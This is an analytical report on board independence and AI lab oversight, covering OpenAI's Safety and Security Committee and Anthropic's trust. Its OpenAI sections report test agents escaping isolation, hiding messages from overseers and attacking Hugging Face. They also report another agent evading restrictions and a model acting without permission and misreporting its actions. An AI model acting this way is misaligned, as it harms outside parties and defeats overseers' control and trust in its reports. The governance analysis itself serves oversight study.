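Researchers can count independent directors from public records, so they know far more about formal independence than about what directors do. They have found little sign that formal independence improves company performance on average. Wintoki (2008) examined more than 6,000 companies between 1991 and 2003 and found that a company's past performance was related to its board structure. After allowing for past performance and unobserved differences between companies, Wintoki found no causal relation between board structure and current performance.

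A stronger way to deal with reverse causation is to study companies that were forced to change their boards. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new rules required American companies to have fully independent audit committees and, soon afterwards, boards with independent majorities. This faith in independence was surprising because eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company at the centre of the scandals, had been independent, as Tung (2011) notes in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*.

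Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* uses the 2003 rules on board independence to compare forced changes with voluntary ones at American listed companies between 1998 and 2009. It accounts for whether a company complied before the rules, whether the year fell before or after them, and how much the board's independence then changed. Return on assets, sales relative to assets and sales growth all fell at companies that had to add independent directors.

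When a rule forces companies to change their boards, it sets the timing of the change, but the affected companies may still differ from the others. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, counted how many of four requirements each company failed to meet, and treated those that needed at least two changes as the affected group. They warn that these companies probably had characteristics that led them to choose their earlier boards. A company with few independent directors might, for example, be new or hard for outsiders to understand.

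Some changes were also superficial. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) notes that companies reclassified some directors and argues that a chief executive can find ways to limit changes he does not want. If a company changes only a director's label, we should not expect him to oversee management any better.

Formal tests may also overlook the ties that make directors lenient. Tung describes a study in which Hwang and Kim examined the chief executives and boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five ties between a director and the chief executive: attending the same university at about the same time, military service, and a shared region of birth, academic discipline or industry. They counted a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent.

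Hwang and Kim found that boards with a majority of directors who were both formally and socially independent paid the chief executive about $3.3 million less than other boards, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Boards that were independent only formally did not pay detectably less than boards that were not independent at all. The extra pay that Hwang and Kim attributed to social ties was associated with worse operating results later. This suggests weak monitoring rather than the other explanation they considered, that complex companies need both friendly advisers and expensive executives.

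Larcker and Tayan (2015) cite Hwang and Kim's study as showing that socially connected directors are less likely to fire a chief executive after poor performance. The evidence for that claim is weaker than they imply. According to Tung, chief executives left less often under socially dependent boards, but the finding that their departures also depended less on performance was not statistically significant. Tung adds that Hwang and Kim did not control for some other sources of influence, such as whether the chief executive took office before the directors joined.

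Supporters of a ban can use these results to argue that if sharing a university and a home region makes directors more generous, working together for a year may too. That is plausible, but shared work, unlike a shared home region, also teaches an overseer about the business. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found that independent directors with experience of a company's industry were better monitors. Having them on the audit committee reduced the manipulation of reported earnings, and having a larger share of them on the pay committee reduced excess pay. Hwang and Kim count a shared industry as a possible source of leniency, while Wang and colleagues find that knowing the industry makes directors stricter. Both could be right if knowing the business improves oversight but closeness to the chief executive weakens it.

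### When outsiders find a company hard to understand

The average effect of independent directors could be close to zero if they improve some companies and harm others. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether the effect depends on how hard it is for outsiders to get information about the company. Adams and Ferreira's friendly-board model gives one reason to expect that it does, since in the model a board's usefulness depends on what its directors know.

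Duchin and colleagues compared the performance of listed American companies in 2000 and 2005. Some already met the new independence rules in 2000, while others had to appoint more independent directors before 2005. The researchers used whether a company fell short of the rules in 2000, mainly the audit-committee rule, to estimate how much of the later change in its board the rules had caused. They then looked at how performance varied with that part of the change. A board that adds a director because the law requires it is probably not reacting to a bad year, so the method removes much of the problem of reverse causation.

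The researchers used forecasts by stock analysts, who predict companies' earnings from outside, to measure how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company. They counted information as easier to get if more analysts followed the company, if their forecasts were closer together, and if the average forecast was more accurate. For example, if ten analysts predict that a supermarket chain will earn between $98 million and $102 million, and it earns $101 million, outsiders evidently understand the business. Outsiders understand a biotechnology company of the same size badly if only two analysts follow it, their forecasts are $20 million and $90 million, and it then loses money. The researchers ranked each company on all three measures and averaged the rankings into a single index.

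Across all the companies together, adding independent directors had no detectable effect. Effects appeared only when the researchers accounted for information costs. The table gives the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors, as Tung reports them. Tobin's q compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the most expensive information |
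|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

A 10% increase amounts to at most about one seat on a board of ten. A 15.8% fall in Tobin's q is a very large effect for one seat, so we can be more confident in the direction of these results than in their size. However, the results on all three measures are consistent, and they were similar when the researchers looked at whether independent directors controlled the board instead of how many there were.

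Duchin and colleagues also asked whether the new directors' skills could explain the results. Having financial expertise, working at a university, or being an executive or consultant elsewhere made no significant difference to performance. Tung infers that independent directors matter more as monitors than as advisers, because special skills should matter more for advice than for monitoring. But Wang and colleagues found that industry experience can help with monitoring too.

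Companies seem to have known only part of this. Boards in the quarter of companies where information was hardest to obtain had fewer independent directors than boards in the quarter where it was easiest, but by one estimate the difference was only 2.7%. Given the effects in the table, such a small adjustment was probably not enough.

Tung raises two problems with the index. Managers can influence it, because analysts' forecasts depend partly on the guidance the company gives them. And directors can demand documents that analysts never see, so a board may understand its company even when analysts don't.

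The index is also harder to apply to highly technical companies, because it measures how hard it is to predict earnings, which may have little to do with how hard it is to judge a product. A large maker of heart monitors might have steady sales and thirty analysts following it, so it would count as easy to understand, yet its directors could still be unable to tell whether a sensor will fail in a cold room. A young software company might count as hard to understand because its profits are uncertain, even though anybody can try its product. The study gives good reason to suspect that outsiders do worse where knowledge is hard to get, but its data do not show whether this applies to technical safety.

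The study also doesn't show what a company should do about the problem. The device company could let the committee run the launch, but it could also add an engineer to the board, commission outside tests or give directors more time. Duchin and colleagues did not test any of these options. They observed boards becoming more independent, and the harm at opaque companies could have come from losing insiders' knowledge or from giving power to people who lacked that knowledge.

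### What heavy monitoring costs

Directors' time is easier to measure than their knowledge, at least roughly. American boards usually have an audit committee, a pay committee and a committee that nominates directors, all of which mainly do monitoring. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) classified a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of these committees. The study covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1998 to 2006. The sample excluded banks, other financial companies and utilities, and had 10,636 observations, each covering one company in one year.

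Boards that monitored intensely did better at oversight on several measures. Chief executives were more likely to leave after poor results and received less excess pay, and managers manipulated earnings less. But pay did not become more closely tied to performance.

The same companies made worse acquisitions. When they announced a purchase, their share prices did 1.5 percentage points worse than those of other buyers. Their market value relative to assets was also lower, by about 2 percentage points at companies with simple operations and about 12 at companies with complex operations, which need more advice. The later journal version, *The costs of intense board monitoring*, adds that innovation suffered and concludes that the harm to advice appears to outweigh the gains in oversight.

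Faleye and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that directors have limited time for each company, so more committee work leaves less time for strategy. The other, according to *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2010), a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, is that innovation involves experiments and expensive mistakes, so a chief executive needs to believe that the board will support him. If he expects it to criticize every failure, he will prefer routine projects.

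In a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees' combined meetings rose from 12 a year in 2000 to 19 in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The share of S&P 1500 companies with intensely monitoring boards rose from 48% in 2000 to 65% in 2004, and was 61% in 2011.

None of these directors took on management duties, so the study doesn't directly test self-review. Its evidence about time is the most relevant to the device committee. If boards oversee better when they spend more time on it, a committee that spends its September negotiating with suppliers should oversee worse. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) supports this. When most outside directors served on three or more companies' boards, profits were lower, and chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. If their independent directors were busy, even boards with an independent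 majority reacted to poor results no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders.

Reverse causation is harder to exclude here than in the study by Duchin and colleagues. Faleye and colleagues report that their results hold after several adjustments for it. But boards decide who sits on which committee, and directors who have lost confidence in a chief executive may put the same few trusted people on every committee. A bad acquisition could then be a sign of the trouble that led to heavier monitoring.

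The outcomes measured in these studies also reflect shareholders' interests. A fall in innovation lowers a company's value, but some of the lost products might have been too risky to sell. An injury to a patient lowers the company's value only if it leads to lawsuits, lost sales or bad publicity. A body responsible for patient safety could reasonably accept less innovation in return for better oversight, even where shareholders would not.

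A board may be able to let some experienced members advise while others monitor, much as Adams and Ferreira proposed with two boards. Faleye and colleagues found that companies were worth more when some independent directors sat on none of the three monitoring committees, but only if those directors had served for more than a year. The finding doesn't show that the advisers could also run projects.

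### Boards whose only insider is the chief executive

Companies have also moved executives off their boards. In 1999, the chief executive was the only employee on the board at 36% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2015, the figure was 75%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence*. Only removing the chief executive would make such a board much more formally independent.

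Faleye (2015), in *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, compared boards whose only insider was the chief executive with other boards at 2,900 American companies between 1998 and 2011. Companies with such boards earned 0.78 percentage points less on their assets, against an average return of 9.7%, and their Tobin's q was 4.2% lower. Their profits were no more or less volatile, so they were not accepting lower returns in exchange for safety.

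Faleye found evidence for two causes. One is that the board may lose regular contact with other executives, who know things that the chief executive does not pass on. If so, the damage should be greatest where outsiders find projects hard to check and the company needs little outside advice. Faleye measured these conditions with an index based on company size, range of business, type of assets and reliance on outside finance. Returns were 0.88 percentage points lower at the companies that most needed insiders on the board, and 0.47 points lower at the rest.

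The other cause is inexperience. Executives who became chief executive without having sat on the board did worse than other internal candidates for two years, then caught up. If boards had simply chosen the wrong people because they knew these executives less well, the gap should have lasted.

Faleye checked for reverse causation more carefully than most. Companies that later removed their other executives had earned an average of 11.0% on their assets in the preceding years, compared with 11.3% at companies that kept them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lower returns also appeared when he compared each company with itself over time, when he looked only at companies that had been doing very well, and when he looked three years ahead. He also matched 144 companies that switched with companies in similar industries that had earned similar profits and never switched, and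 found that the companies that switched did worse afterwards.

Faleye also examined 184 companies that had to create an independent majority on their boards after 2002. Those that removed every executive except the chief executive from the board did worse than those that kept some others. However, the law required only a majority, and the companies chose whether to go further. A powerful chief executive might have used the new rules as an excuse to remove colleagues who could challenge him. Faleye cites research by Joseph and others which found that companies were more likely to adopt boards with only one executive when it suited a powerful chief executive, who then became the main link between the company and its outside directors. The chief executive's power could therefore explain both the board's makeup and the poor results.

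For the device company, these findings support giving the board a second source of information. If the head of engineering sat on the board, she might mention the faulty sensor that the launch executive had left out of the safety file. She might not want to contradict the chief executive in front of the directors, but they could at least ask her. But this would give a manager an oversight role, so the study does not show that the committee should run the launch.

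### Interim chief executives and former managers

Studies that compare whole boards cannot show whether a director is lenient when reviewing work she managed. Directors who serve as interim chief executive and then return to the board would be a closer test, since American exchanges normally let them count as independent again. But companies often need an interim chief executive because something has gone wrong. If a company's accounts later prove unreliable, the cause may be the original problem, the sudden change of leadership, or the returning director's reluctance to criticise her own decisions.

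A fairer comparison would match companies where a director stepped in as interim chief executive with companies that lost their chief executives in similar circumstances but chose an employee below board level. Researchers could then check how quickly each board, once it had a permanent chief executive, corrected mistakes made during the interim period. Sudden deaths would be especially useful because they happen at healthy companies as well as troubled ones. The researchers would also have to separate interim mistakes from older ones, which a director returning to the board might be willing to expose.

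Another way to test whether board members protect their own past work is to study German managers who move to the supervisory board of the same company. It is better to compare decisions within each company than to compare companies that elect their former chief executive with those that do not, because owners are more likely to elect one who did well. Suppose a company has two factories that lose equal amounts of money, one opened by the former chief executive and the other by his successor. If the company takes longer to close his factory than his successor's after he joins the supervisory board, and companies without a former chief executive on the board show no such delay, he is probably protecting his own work.

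Neither group matches the device committee exactly, because all three of the committee's members would run the launch together and then review it together, with no break in between.

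## OpenAI: a safety committee with the power to halt releases

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop it from releasing an AI model. Like the device committee before the chief executive asked it to run the launch, this committee can block a technical product that other people build. Critics complain that OpenAI's overseers are too close to its managers, which is a reason for the committee to keep its distance. They also complain that the overseers may know too little about what the managers are doing, which is a reason for the committee to get more involved.

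### How the chief executive left the committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included executives, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety.

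The new board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman led it with three other directors, and it made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The chief scientist and the head of security were also members (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee was first given 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safety practices, so Altman and these two managers were assessing practices they were partly responsible for. Altman's role was likely to attract scrutiny, according to Fortune (2024), because Jan Leike, a safety leader who had just resigned, had accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

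This arrangement put managers on an oversight body rather than giving overseers management duties, but it carried the same risk that people would review their own work. OpenAI ended it in September 2024. Altman left the committee but stayed on the full board, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

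In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by staff of two advocacy groups. Several of the concessions concern the committee:

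- It belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may observe the meetings of the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.

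The company's directors must also base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI had now promised two state governments that the committee would have those powers, so taking them back would be harder.

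### How a model gets released

OpenAI sets out its release procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because it was the company's first model to reach Critical, the framework's highest danger level, for cybersecurity.

Under the framework, staff first test what a model can do and report the results. They found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and turn them into a working attack. For a model this capable, staff must also report on the safeguards against misuse. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend the release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and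 can make decisions without the group.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The committee can review his decision and demand further information. The framework, which predates the agreements with the attorneys general, lets the board reverse the decision. Under the agreements, the committee can itself require a halt.

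| Step | Who takes it | In Fama and Jensen's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, build safeguards, propose a release | Staff | Initiation |
| Recommend whether to go ahead | Safety Advisory Group | Initiation, with some checking |
| Decide whether to go ahead | Chief executive or delegate | Ratification within the company |
| Review the decision and halt the release if necessary | Safety and Security Committee | Ratification |
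| Release the model | Staff | Implementation |
| Read reports on the model after its release | Safety and Security Committee | Monitoring |

The chief executive's step is the hardest to classify because he ratifies what his staff propose but also leads the people who wrote the proposal and will carry it out. From the Foundation's point of view, his decision is therefore more like the company's final proposal, and the committee provides the first check by people who do not work for him. Altman decides first and the committee can overrule him, which may explain why some accounts describe him as the final decision-maker and others the committee.

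The committee takes no part in initiating or implementing decisions, so on paper it has no management duties. The closest it comes to one is approving the company's safety framework, which OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would do. It may therefore one day have to question tests that it approved.

It is less clear whether a release has to wait for the safety committee. The device committee must approve units before they ship, so they stay put until it decides. In its framework, OpenAI says only that the safety committee can review decisions, which suggests that a model could be released unless the committee objects. Suppose Altman approves a model on Monday for release on Thursday, and the committee cannot meet until Friday. If the committee has to approve each release, the model waits, but if it only has a right to object, the model may already be in use. The contract that sets out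 the committee's approval right would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

Astra's release also raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified strict enough safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI declared Astra Critical without having made the update, and argues that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replies in effect that the company had delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections and reduced the risk enough to satisfy the framework. An oversight committee is well placed to judge such a dispute, but OpenAI's account does not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered the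 question.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

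This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. It also suggests that the committee usually looks at a model before release, which makes the Monday-to-Thursday problem less likely. The informal delays are as informative as the formal ones, because asking for more data shows that the committee at least noticed something was missing.

But two requests are hard to interpret without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed, which models it delayed, for how long and why. Either request could have been for a three-day delay to finish a report or a three-month delay over a serious danger. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. A better test would be a case in which the managers badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused, but no such case is public.

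### A failure that happened before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as agents, each working through a long task by itself, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. But the agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

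OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this, according to Not For Private Gain and to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that they did not need to stop it |
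| 4–7 July | Agents crashed the shared server; staff repaired it and resumed the tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led staff to discover what the agents had done |

None of these was a decision to release a model. The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never planned to release it publicly. A committee that acts only before a launch would have had no occasion to act on this one. But the agreements also give the committee oversight of safety practices during development, so it could have asked how staff supervised these tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

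The incident supports the argument that distant overseers hear too little. OpenAI says that the managers who dealt with the crashed server in July did not know about the message board, although one of the company's teams had seen signs of it in May. A committee that relied on those managers for its briefings could not have learned about it from them, but a committee employee who talked regularly to the testing teams might have heard about it. However, the team that saw the messages did not realise how serious they were, so the employee might not have either.

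The committee may also matter more for internal models than for public ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. A company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties in California. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework* and says it mostly covers models the company releases. OpenAI (2026) responds that the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. If both are right, the law does less to enforce OpenAI's promises about internal models, and more of that enforcement falls to the company's own overseers.

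### What changed after the attack

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its security rules. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that automated monitors would now watch all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors had not covered the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent (Fortune, 2026).

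The new rules give more power to employees. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not say that the committee would have either power. It said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack, which in Fama and Jensen's terms is monitoring. There is no public evidence that the committee now approves training runs or security measures.

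A committee of part-time directors should not approve most of these decisions, because it cannot meet within 30 minutes and would soon be directing the research if it ruled on every run. It could, however, rule on the largest runs. OpenAI held back its biggest planned run for weeks before restarting it on 28 August, which left plenty of time to ask the committee. If staff had proposed the restart and the committee had only said yes or no, it would have been ratifying a decision, as it does with a release. The committee could therefore have more say over training without taking on management duties.

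OpenAI also plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but the committee's role in this is unclear. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. Under the 2025 version, however, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on proposed changes and the company's leadership decides. The committee might still review the result, as it can other decisions.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

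In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither that article nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports any involvement by the committee.

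The simplest reading is that the managers withdrew the model themselves. That counts in their favour, since they gave up a planned release and had to explain the decision the day before the company's annual developer conference. We learn little from this about the committee, because it may never have had a proposal to judge.

The committee could still have influenced the decision. Managers who expect a refusal have little reason to ask for approval, and this may also have been true at the Israeli companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. If Jain's team knew that Kolter would want to see the results on honesty, it might have applied a stricter standard from the start. The committee's minutes could show whether it discussed the model before the managers dropped it.

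Another event that month suggests the new rules for employees also need checking. On 20 September an agent in training got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. That is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for its most serious alerts, although Mint does not say whether this alert was one of them. A committee that monitored the new rules would want to know why stopping the run took so long.

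### Part-time members with no known staff

Not For Private Gain published its criticism in early September 2026, before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The campaign, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, bases its argument partly on what the company has not disclosed, so some of its concerns may have good answers that nobody has published. It makes three complaints about the committee's ability to do its job.

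The committee's members are all part-time directors with other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company. The committee is supposed to oversee a company that can train, test and release several powerful models in a year. Studies of company boards suggest that busy directors monitor less well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many days the members spend on the committee.

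The committee members also seem to have no staff of their own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anybody to help oversee the company, even though the agreements require the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the campaign, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Without staff, members have to rely on reports from the company's employees and briefings from its managers. Kolter's expertise should help him notice gaps in a report, but he would still have to ask the company to fill them.

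The campaign's remaining complaint is that the boards overlap. The Foundation had ten directors at the time, and all of them except Kolter, including Altman, were also directors of the company it controls. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major customer. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

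Although the committee has no management duties, the overlap still puts it in an awkward position. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman help govern the company as directors and judge some of its actions as committee members. Suppose the company's board approves a plan that depends on launching a model by March, and the committee sees worrying test results in February. To halt the launch, three of its members would have to disrupt a plan they had voted for. This is the milder kind of self-review that a German supervisory board faces after it consents to a purchase.

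### An overseer that also gives grants

The Foundation also runs its own grant program, which funds medical research, help for workers and communities adjusting to AI, and work to protect society against AI's dangers. In an appendix on the Foundation's double task of oversight and grantmaking, Not For Private Gain values its stake in the company at close to $200 billion and reports that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. The Foundation has to choose causes, hire people and pay out money, which are all management duties.

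The grants are separate from the decisions that the committee reviews. Choosing a medical charity gives a director no stake in whether an AI model is safe. Directors therefore rarely review their own decisions, and the Foundation does not break Fama and Jensen's rule, which applies to each decision separately.

The grants could weaken oversight by taking up the Foundation's time and staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. Directors could easily put grants first, because grants produce visible results, such as a new clinic, while good oversight may produce only a delay that the public never hears about. But the grant programme may not be why the committee lacks staff, since the Foundation has enough money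 to hire people for both jobs.

At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to describe the Foundation mainly as a giver of grants. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI has lost sight of the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. That reads a lot into an answer about research staff, but it would be worrying if the chair did see the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that one strength of the agreements was their improvement on earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants, with little control over the business.

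The grants also give the Foundation a reason to care about the company's value. If halting a release lowered the value of its stake by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to give away in a year. Under the agreements, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But the Foundation is itself a shareholder and spends its money on the mission, so directors could persuade themselves that a higher share price serves the mission too. This problem would remain if the Foundation handed all its grantmaking to another charity but kept the stake to pay for it, because the problem comes from owning shares.

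An overseer can also spend its money on causes that suit the company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it from their businesses, and warns that the Foundation may be paying for things that OpenAI would otherwise have bought for itself. If so, the Foundation's staff would in effect be doing some of OpenAI's public relations, and might come to see themselves as colleagues of OpenAI's employees.

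### OpenAI's new overseer

OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to meet the attorneys general's condition that a second director join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board by late October. If the committee's other members have not changed, two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board.

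Christiano's public record is some evidence that he thinks independently, and he seems willing to disagree with the company. He has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The Foundation presents this as a strength and says its governance is better with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

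He also worked in OpenAI's management from 2017 to 2021, leading its research on making AI systems behave as intended. He helped to develop a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Five years have passed since he left, which is longer than the cooling-off periods that American stock exchanges and internal auditors use. But the method is still influential, so he may sometimes have to judge the results of an approach he helped to create. He also advises the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

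Adding another director does not give the committee any staff. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. By early September 2026 the first report was nearly due, but the company had not yet published it. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include how often the committee has used its powers, what managers told the committee about the events before the July attack, and how much money and staff the committee has. Those facts would show whether the committee lacks information or whether its work just gets little publicity.

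Public evidence suggests that the committee is involved too little rather than too much. It has used its power to delay releases, but it has no known way to learn about problems that managers have missed or not reported. A few full-time analysts could read test results and alerts as they come in, question the teams and report to Kolter. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI developer, might also help. The analysts should not design the company's safeguards or direct its tests, because the committee would then be judging its own staff's work. Their employer also matters, because the agreements allow the Foundation to use people supplied by the company, and an analyst who hopes to return to a job at OpenAI may hesitate to delay its next model.

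## Anthropic: trustees who advise managers and appoint directors

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a board of directors oversees the managers. A group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors and advises the managers. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic has not said that its trustees can. The trustees' influence depends on whom they put on the board and whether managers take their advice.

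Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits, but the public cannot hold them to account. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 to address this, describing it as a different kind of stockholder that elects directors for the sake of the company's mission. Anthropic also gained ordinary stockholders in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

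### Who the trustees are

The trust is meant to have five members. It had four on 21 October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

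Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and trustees have elected their successors since. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues decide each year whether to keep them. However, they must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers. The chief executive therefore has a say, though no veto, in who oversees his company.

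The trustees have strong formal independence from Anthropic's financial results. They hold no shares in the company, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic said when Bernanke joined in July 2026. A delayed launch would cost them nothing, but it could cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars. The trustees also have no grants to manage. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, but Kahn notes that this fund is separate from the trust.

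The trustees may be less well equipped to judge technical dangers. Shah is the only one of the original five who remains, and Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, observed that the trustees knew about foreign policy and economics but seemed less able to represent concerns about losing control of AI. Stubbs is a scientist, but his field is astrophysics. The trustees may need someone else to tell them whether to believe an engineer who says a model's safety tests are reliable.

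A trustee who hopes for a job at the company may also avoid annoying the people who could offer it, even if he owns no shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The article mentions no waiting period between the two jobs. There is no evidence that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee.

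### A majority that depends on one seat

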